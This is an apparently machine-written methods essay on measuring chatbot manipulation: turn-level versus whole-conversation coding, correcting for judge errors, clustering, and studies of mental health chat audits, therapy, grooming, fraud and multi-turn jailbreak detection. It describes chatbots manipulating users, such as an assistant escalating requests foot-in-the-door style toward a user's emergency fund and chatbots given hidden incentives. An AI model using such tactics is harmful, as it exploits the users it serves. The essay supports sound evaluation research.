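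Rates per user also differ from rates per message. OpenAI published both in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). According to the German news site heise online, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed signs of a mental health problem such as psychosis or mania. If the average user sends 20 messages a week, 10,000 users send 200,000 messages. About 20 of those messages, from about seven people, would show such signs.

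### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true manipulation rate from the flagged rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. The correction uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of manipulative turns it flags) and specificity (the share of clean turns it leaves unflagged).

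The flagged turns are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes this mixture as an equation and solves it for the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96% flags 8.8% of turns as manipulative. The corrected rate is (0.088 + 0.96 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.048/0.76, or about 6.3%. In 1,000 turns, about 63 would be manipulative, and the judge would flag about 51 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 37 of the 937 clean turns, so over 40% of its 88 flags would be wrong.

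The correction raises the same judge's flagged rate from 30.3% to 34.6%, so the two rates end up further apart. Lee and colleagues explain that the flagged rate is too high when the true rate is low, because the many clean turns produce more false alarms than there are missed cases. Missed cases outnumber false alarms at high true rates, which makes the flagged rate too low. For this judge, the two kinds of mistake balance at a true rate of about 17%.

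The corrected rate can be very imprecise. If researchers estimated the judge's specificity and sensitivity from 100 clean and 100 manipulative turns, the 6.3% would have a margin of error of about 4.8 percentage points, even if the flagged rate were exact. With 1,000 clean turns, the margin would shrink to about 1.6 points. Adding more manipulative turns would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then using its results to decide how many examples of each kind to collect.

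The sample also has to resemble the chats being measured. Akbulut and colleagues report that, on clear examples, their judge had an accuracy of 94.8%, a precision of 92.8% (the share of its flags that were right) and a sensitivity of 93.8%, which together imply a specificity of roughly 95%. Correcting for these error rates would reduce the 8.8% to a little under 5%, but it would also make the 1.9% for chatbots told to help negative, which is impossible. The judge must have raised false alarms less often on those chats than on the validation examples. The examples also tested one cue at a time, while the published rates count responses with any of eight cues.

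Very small samples can produce negative rates too. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one estimate of specificity was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates that used it fell below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. It also notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge errs equally often on each, which is doubtful if one model argues forcefully and another is neutral.

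To correct the rate of manipulative conversations, researchers need error rates for whole conversations. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of turns has a specificity of 98% for turns. Under the any-turn rule, its specificity drops to 82% for ten-turn chats and 45% for forty-turn chats.

### Sequences with no flagged turn

The any-turn rule can also miss manipulation completely. Suppose the savings-app assistant ends with "Could you lock away your emergency fund for three years?", without mentioning the user's family. Even a strict coder would probably flag none of its eight turns, although it makes three requests, each larger than the last, and the user agrees to all of them. In 1,000 such chats, the turn rate and the conversation rate would both be zero. No threshold, average or adjustment for length can change that, because every turn has the same label as a turn in a harmless chat.

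The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help either, because it estimates how many manipulative turns the judge missed. Here the judge labelled each turn correctly, and the manipulation lies in how the turns fit together. People could read a random sample of whole chats and estimate how many contain a manipulative sequence, but that estimate would come from their new labels, not from the turn labels.

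*Catching One in Five* describes a similar problem with a food-ordering chatbot. An automatic check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects. When nothing is flagged, the correction can't return a rate above zero. The check failed mainly because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules and ignored the judge's quality scores, not because it missed a sequence. Still, researchers can't infer the true rate from a flagged rate of zero unless they know what the check could detect.

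Missed sequences and false alarms can also cancel out. Suppose 180 of 1,000 ten-turn chats contain a sequence with no manipulative turn, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of clean turns. It will flag about 180 chats, so its conversation rate of 18% will match the true rate only by coincidence. Only about 32 of the flagged chats will contain a sequence, and even those will have been flagged because of false alarms.

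### Why 2,000 turns aren't 2,000 observations

Suppose researchers code 200 ten-turn chats and the judge flags 8.8% of the 2,000 turns. The usual formula for independent observations gives a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. But turns from one chat share a user, topic and earlier messages. Once researchers know that a chatbot used guilt in turn 4, they learn less from turn 5 than they would from a turn in a new chat.

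The design effect measures how much this matters:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of turns per chat, and *ρ* measures how much more alike two turns from the same chat are than two turns from different chats. *ρ* is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if all turns in a chat have the same label. Dividing the total number of turns by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

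Even a small correlation of *ρ* = 0.1 produces a design effect of 1.9 for groups of ten and 3.4 for groups of 25, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). If *ρ* is 0.3 in the 200 chats, the design effect is 3.7. The 2,000 turns then provide as much information as about 540 independent ones, and the margin of error rises from 1.2 to 2.4 points.

Model B is the extreme case, because its chats are flagged either throughout or not at all. Its 1,000 turns give only as much information as 100 independent observations, so the margin around its 20% turn rate is about 7.8 points instead of 2.5. Model A is an unusual exception because none of its chats has more than one flag. Turns from the same chat are therefore slightly less alike than turns from different chats, and the margin around its 6% turn rate shrinks from about 1.5 points to 1.0.

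Real chats vary in length, which makes the simple formula less accurate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the actual scores to measure how strongly items in the same group vary together. Another option is the bootstrap:

1. Draw conversations at random from the data, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Keep all the turns of each conversation together.
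2. Calculate the turn rate and the conversation rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each rate.

Drawing individual turns instead would break up the chats and usually make the range too narrow.

Conversations can be related as well. If several come from one user, researchers should draw users and keep all their conversations. This would matter in data like OpenAI's, where most heavy users of voice chat rarely or never triggered a typical classifier, while a few triggered it in more than half their conversations. Jamil and Schmitt's conversations were related by scenario, because all eight models answered the same 500 scenarios. They drew whole scenarios 5,000 times, keeping all eight models' conversations for each.

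The bootstrap can also include uncertainty about the judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to estimate how often pairs of reviews of scientific papers made similar points. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew a new set of 82 papers and new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then applied the Rogan-Gladen correction. A study of manipulation could do the same with conversations instead of papers.

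None of these methods works well with few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 groups. With 20 chats, the error bars may be too narrow even if each chat has 100 turns. For small clustered datasets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) offers a Bayesian model that represents the groups directly. Collecting more chats is better still. 100 new chats of ten turns will usually improve the estimate more than 1,000 extra turns from the same 20 users.

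### Figures to publish

A published study should give readers enough numbers to recalculate its rates:

- The numbers of users, conversations and persuader turns, with the shortest, median and longest conversation.
- The turn rate and the conversation rate, each with its numerator and denominator, and the rule for flagging a conversation.
- The number of conversations with no flagged turns, one, two and so on, separately for each conversation length. From this table, readers can apply a stricter rule or see whether a few chats supplied most of the flags.
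- The judge's sensitivity and specificity for the unit in the headline rate, with the number of human labels behind each and how the researchers chose those examples.
- The raw rate beside any corrected one.
- A 95% range for each rate, and whether the researchers resampled conversations, users or scenarios.
- The number of conversations with a sequence such as foot-in-the-door, and how many of those had no flagged turn. If nobody looked for sequences, the study should say so instead of reporting zero.

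## Testing the two units on the same transcripts

Studies that report different rates of manipulation usually differ in their chatbots, users and definitions as well as their coding units. Researchers can isolate the effect of the unit by scoring the same transcripts both turn by turn and as whole conversations. Studies of mental health chats, therapy, online grooming and fraud have applied more than one unit to the same conversations, though mostly for other purposes.

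### 810 chats with simulated users

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested how nine chatbots respond to people with mental health problems. In their method, SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays a user who tries to provoke a harmful reply. Each simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting a false belief confirmed. Each chatbot was tested three times on every combination of vulnerability and aim, which produced 810 chats.

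In the paper, a turn is a whole exchange. One judge model scored each of the 6,329 exchanges from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior, and another scored each whole chat on the same scale. Concerning behavior is much broader than manipulation. It includes agreeing with a delusion, even if the chatbot isn't steering the user towards anything.

A chat's average exchange score correlated with its overall score at 0.87. Scores also rose as the chats went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis.

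Scoring each exchange revealed patterns that one score per chat would hide. Some chats stayed harmless, some gradually got worse, some became harmful just after the first exchange and stayed that way, and some got worse and then improved. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found the first reply in each chat that scored 7 or more, replaced it with a safer one and let the chat continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's scores were roughly 0.4 points lower than in the unedited version. The effect was small, but with only a conversation score, the researchers couldn't have known which reply to replace.

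### What a correlation of 0.87 leaves open

Claude Opus 4.5 scored the whole chats, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each exchange without the earlier messages. The two sets of scores therefore differ in unit, context and judge. Xu and colleagues' comparison of auditors in *LH-DECEPTION* was narrower, because both auditors labelled single steps and differed mainly in how much history they were given.

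Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the nine chatbots, so it scored its own replies in 90 chats. In a separate test, models rated their own replies about 0.9 points less concerning than other judges did. Self-scoring probably had little effect on the correlation, since Opus 4.5 also gave Sonnet 4.5's chats almost the lowest possible score.

Weilnhammer and colleagues deliberately left out the earlier messages. A judge that has seen earlier trouble might score later replies more harshly, which would make the chats seem to get worse even if the replies stayed the same. But without the earlier messages, the judge misses replies that are harmful only in context.

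Ending chats early may have raised the correlation between the turn-level and whole-conversation scores. A chat stopped after ten exchanges, or sooner if the simulated user decided that the chatbot had failed. Suppose a chat stops after four exchanges that score 2, 2, 2 and 9. The average is 3.75, but six more exchanges scoring 2 would lower it to 2.7. When the researchers continued the chats that had stopped early, the overall scores rose by only 5.4%, so stopping early had little effect on those scores. It could still have raised the correlation by leaving out harmless exchanges that would have lowered the average.

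The chatbots also differed widely, from almost faultless to concerning with nearly every kind of user. Any two sensible measures would agree on differences that large, so the correlation might be lower among chats from a single chatbot.

Even a perfect correlation between exchange scores and overall scores wouldn't mean that both flag chats at the same rate. Suppose five chats have average exchange scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and overall scores of 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10. Both sets of scores rank the chats identically, but flagging scores of 7 or more would catch three chats by overall score and none by average exchange score.

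Rare sequences barely affect the correlation either. Suppose eight of the 810 chats contain a tactic that only the conversation judge can detect, so the exchange judge ranks them lowest and the conversation judge ranks them highest. If the two judges rank the other 802 chats in the same order, the correlation is still 0.94.

### How doctors' ratings compared

Twenty-seven doctors gave 488 ratings of the exchanges, which correlated with the judge's scores at 0.49. When two doctors rated the same exchange, their ratings correlated at 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as another clinician. That is fair, but clinicians agree so little that this is not a demanding standard.

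For whole chats, agreement between the judge and a psychiatrist was 0.73 on a different statistic, the intraclass correlation. This doesn't show that whole chats are easier to judge. The psychiatrist was one of the paper's authors and had helped to write the user profiles and choose the scales. The 27 doctors included general practitioners and an anaesthetist, and most didn't state a specialty. Only one person rated the whole chats, so we don't know how well two people would agree on them.

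### Therapy sessions: counts and overall ratings

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps clients resolve mixed feelings about changing a habit, such as drinking. Researchers have long coded these sessions at two levels. *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (2021) describes a widely used manual in which coders assign each utterance to a category and rate the whole session from 1 to 5 on several qualities.

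The two levels don't always cover the same text. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), the ratings cover the whole session, but the counts come from a random 20-minute segment. A therapist whose best moments fell outside that segment could therefore get a high rating but poor counts.

*Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention* reports how well two raters agreed at both levels, again as intraclass correlations. The table shows some of the results.

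| What the raters scored | Level | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Session rating | 0.83 |
| Empathy | Session rating | 0.53 |
| Overall spirit of motivational interviewing | Session rating | 0.33 |
| Giving information | Count | 0.86 |
| Simple reflections | Count | 0.83 |
| Recommended techniques | Count | 0.81 |
| Discouraged techniques | Count | 0.37 |

Counts were mostly more reliable, except for the discouraged techniques. These include telling a client what to do, as in "You need to stop using drugs", so they are probably the closest on the list to a manipulation cue. The estimates are also very imprecise, with a 95% interval for overall spirit of −0.62 to 0.72.

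Raters can also agree on counts more easily than on labels. If two raters each find six reflections, their counts match perfectly even if they picked different utterances. Studies of manipulation that compare only the total number of flagged turns could overestimate the reliability of their coding in the same way.

Another trial, *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, dropped all five of its session ratings because raters agreed too little on them, and relied on the counts instead.

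Researchers have also asked which level predicts whether clients change. One theory is that specific techniques lead clients to speak in favour of changing, and that this talk leads to change. Another emphasises the therapist's empathy and general spirit, which are usually rated across the whole session. Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2017), in *Proceedings of the 14th annual conference of INEBRIA*, outline a meta-analysis of both theories that covers 36 studies and 3,025 people.

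*Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* summarises a meta-analysis that tested both. Recommended techniques were associated with more talk both for and against change. The share of this talk that favoured change predicted clients' later behaviour, but the amount in favour did not. The meta-analysis found no support for the theory about empathy and spirit.

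The utterance codes therefore did better here. But if raters can't agree on a session's spirit, random error in the ratings could hide a real effect. Also, the measure that predicted behavior was based on what clients said, not what therapists did. The equivalent in a manipulation study would be the user's replies, which aren't included in a count of the chatbot's tactics.

### Grooming and fraud

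In online grooming, an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. Entrants in PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012), a public competition, had to identify offenders in chat logs and then find the lines most typical of their behavior. A label for a person can draw on all of that person's conversations, so the person is a larger unit than the conversation. According to *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile*, a paper by one group of entrants, the training data had 66,914 conversations and 97,671 users, of whom 142 were offenders.

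The organisers gave no guidelines on which lines counted as grooming, so the group built its own word list from the known stages of grooming. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) reports that most entrants either used word lists or reused message-level predictions from the first task. They also searched for lines only among the users they had already marked as suspicious. If a program missed an offender in the first task, it also missed all of that person's lines in the second, so the two results aren't independent tests of the units.

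In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) describe how training a detector with whole-chat labels can go wrong. Earlier researchers cut long chats into segments and gave every segment the label of the full chat. Many segments of an offender's chat contain few risky messages, so the detector learns to treat ordinary talk as dangerous.

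An and colleagues used labels for individual messages instead. They treated exchanges of personal information as harmless, because these also occur in normal chats. This should reduce false alarms, but it leaves much of an offender's preparation unlabelled.

They also counted an alarm as correct only if it came at a risky message. A chat-level measure would count an alarm at an offender's first "hello" as a success. Gressel and colleagues found the same problem when a safety filter flagged scam chats on the wrong evidence.

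Chat length is another problem in this dataset. The grooming chats in the test set averaged 2,050 turns and the ordinary ones 36, partly because the ordinary ones were short segments of longer conversations. A program that only counted messages might classify whole chats quite well.

*Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025) studies social engineering, in which a fraudster tricks someone into handing over information or access. It uses 1,400 simulated chats between professionals. Labels on 400 of them mark each message that asks for personal information and whether the whole chat is malicious. A chat can contain such requests without being malicious, since an honest recruiter may also need a phone number. Even when judged as whole conversations, 57 of the 400 chats were highly ambiguous.

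ConvoSentinel, a social engineering detector, checks individual messages before judging the conversation. A later comparison, *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025), reports accuracy of 0.43 to 0.59 when it ran on Llama 3 and 0.61 to 0.71 on GPT-4o. These scores are for the complete system, so they don't show how much the message and conversation stages each contributed.

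### Adding up turns or relating them

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, ran a cleaner test of whether relating turns to one another improves detection. Their detectors for harmful chats with AI systems all used the same model to turn each message into a numerical summary. One detector averaged the summaries, and another also learned how the messages related to one another. On 14,038 chats, the first detected 75.6% of the harmful ones and the second detected 92.1%, with fewer false alarms.

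Much of the better detector's gain seems to have come from relating the messages to one another. A version that could focus on particular words in any message, but couldn't relate the message summaries to one another, detected only 78.3%. The comparison with averaging is weaker evidence, because one harmful message among twenty barely changes an average, and the better detector might have gained simply by giving that message more weight.

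In Tan and colleagues' five-turn dialogues, tracking risk across turns made little difference. Their software stops a dialogue if a single turn is risky enough or if the running total of risk gets too high. It behaved similarly with either rule alone, and on average it first intervened around the second turn. The running total might matter more in longer dialogues, where there are more turns to add up. The judge's score for each turn also took earlier messages into account, so even the single-turn rule drew on context.

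Three general-purpose filters that checked one turn at a time left harmful help in roughly 27% to 40% of the dialogues, compared with 2% to 5% for Tan and colleagues' software. The software's specific focus on relationship manipulation probably contributed more to this gap than its running total did, since the one-turn rule did about as well without the total.

### Predicting a change of mind

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, participants rated their belief in a statement before and after their chat. GPT-4o then scored every conversation with prompts from earlier research, including MentalManip and CLAIM. Nearly all of these scores were effectively uncorrelated with the size of the belief change (correlations between −0.05 and 0.04).

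The exception was a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, with a correlation of 0.137. A yes-or-no label from the same earlier study, for whether the chatbot had used any unethical strategy, had a correlation of −0.023. Unlike in the therapy research, a broad impression predicted the outcome better than a label for tactics. But it accounted for only about 2% of the variation, and persuasiveness isn't the same as manipulation. All of the scores covered whole conversations, so the study doesn't test whether turn labels would have done better.

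### Running one judge both ways

A team can avoid most of SIM-VAIL's complications by using one judge model and one set of definitions at both levels, on chats that don't stop at the first failure. It should then compare the verdicts chat by chat. Suppose 1,000 chats give these results:

| | Whole-chat judge flags the chat | Whole-chat judge clears the chat |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flagged turn | 100 | 60 |
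| No flagged turn | 40 | 800 |

Of the 200 chats that the judge flags at either level, it flags 100 at only one level, even though the two conversation rates are similar (16% and 14%).

People should read the 100 chats where the two methods disagree. The 60 flagged only turn by turn may contain false alarms, or real cues that the judge missed when it read the whole chat. The 40 flagged only as whole chats may contain manipulation spread across turns that look harmless individually, or coincidences that the judge mistook for a plan. The team can also have the judge relabel each turn with the earlier messages visible. If this resolves a conflict, missing context was probably the cause.

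### Shuffling, cutting and pairing

The planted-sequence test measures how many known tactics a judge finds. A team can also edit transcripts to check what the judge's verdict depends on. The savings-app chat shows which labels should change after an edit.

| Version | Sequence of requests | Use of the user's worry | Possible guilt cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Gradual escalation | Adaptive probing | Yes |
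| Requests in reverse order | None | Adaptive probing | Yes |
| Last exchange cut | Foot-in-the-door | Information gathering only | No |
| Honest adviser | Two rising requests, announced in advance | Information gathering only | No |

To test whether the judge is responding to the order of requests, it is better to move whole exchanges and change only the order that matters. Putting all the messages in random order is quicker, but replies then answer the wrong questions and the judge may react to the muddle. In the savings-app chat, the request for the emergency fund would come first, followed by the requests for 500 dollars and then 20, with the words "now" and "as well" removed. Swapping only the 20 and the 500 wouldn't be enough, because the emergency fund would still follow two smaller requests. If the judge still reports escalation after the full reversal, it is responding to the presence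 of several requests and not to their order.

The team also needs to know how often the judge's verdict changes when it rereads an unedited chat. If 8% of verdicts change on a second reading, a change in 10% after shuffling is hardly evidence that the judge uses the order.

Removing the last exchange should change the conversation labels as the table shows. If the judge read only the messages up to each turn, the labels on earlier turns should stay the same. If the judge read the whole chat before labelling each turn, any consistent change in the earlier labels measures the effect of hindsight.

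An innocent twin is a harmless chat that matches a manipulative one as closely as possible. The adviser and the savings-app assistant send the same messages in turns 2 to 7. A judge that reads those turns in isolation should give them the same labels in both chats, apart from random variation.

The judge should get credit only when it flags the manipulative chat and clears its twin, so a judge that flags everything scores zero. If its errors are independent, a judge that flags 90% of manipulative chats and 40% of twins gets about 54% of pairs right.

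The team can write two more versions, one changing only the adviser's opening announcement and the other only its final recommendation, to learn which affects the verdict. It can also make twins automatically, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did when they kept the start of a chat, rewrote one reply and let the models continue. People should check that the rewritten version is harmless.

Tan and colleagues' results show that some errors appear only when software is tested on harmless chats. Once their software had no information about which users were potential victims, it missed no more attackers than before, but it wrongly blocked 7.6% of victims' dialogues with one chatbot and 5.2% with another.

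### Tactics assigned by instruction

A team can get labelled transcripts with little effort by telling a chatbot which tactics to use. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, four of the six groups talked to a chatbot with a hidden incentive. Before each reply, the software drew three tactics at random and offered them to the chatbot, which chose one or none and recorded its choice as the label for that reply.

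Such a label shows what the chatbot reported trying to do, which may not be what it did. Two trained annotators chose the same tactic for only 55% of 98 turns (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47). They agreed more on how manipulative whole conversations were (alpha of 0.61), but rated only 17 of them.

The chatbot's definitions can also conflict with a coder's. Its list illustrated foot-in-the-door with a single message that calls the full programme a big commitment and suggests a free trial instead. The example includes no earlier agreement, so a judge that requires one would be right to reject the label. Scoring the judge against the chatbot's record would count that rejection as a mistake.

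The fraud dataset has a similar limitation. For 1,000 of its 1,400 chats, the label records whether the simulated sender had instructions to attempt social engineering, not whether it made the attempt.

A good judge can score poorly when a chatbot doesn't follow its instructions to use a tactic. Suppose a team tells a chatbot to use foot-in-the-door in 200 chats, the chatbot does so in 150, and the judge correctly finds 135 of those. The judge has detected the tactic in 68% of the chats where it was assigned, but in 90% of the chats where it was used. People should therefore check a sample of the chats for the tactic before anyone scores the judge. They should also check a sample of chats without the instruction, since Contro and colleagues' raters found manipulation even in some conversations written to be helpful.
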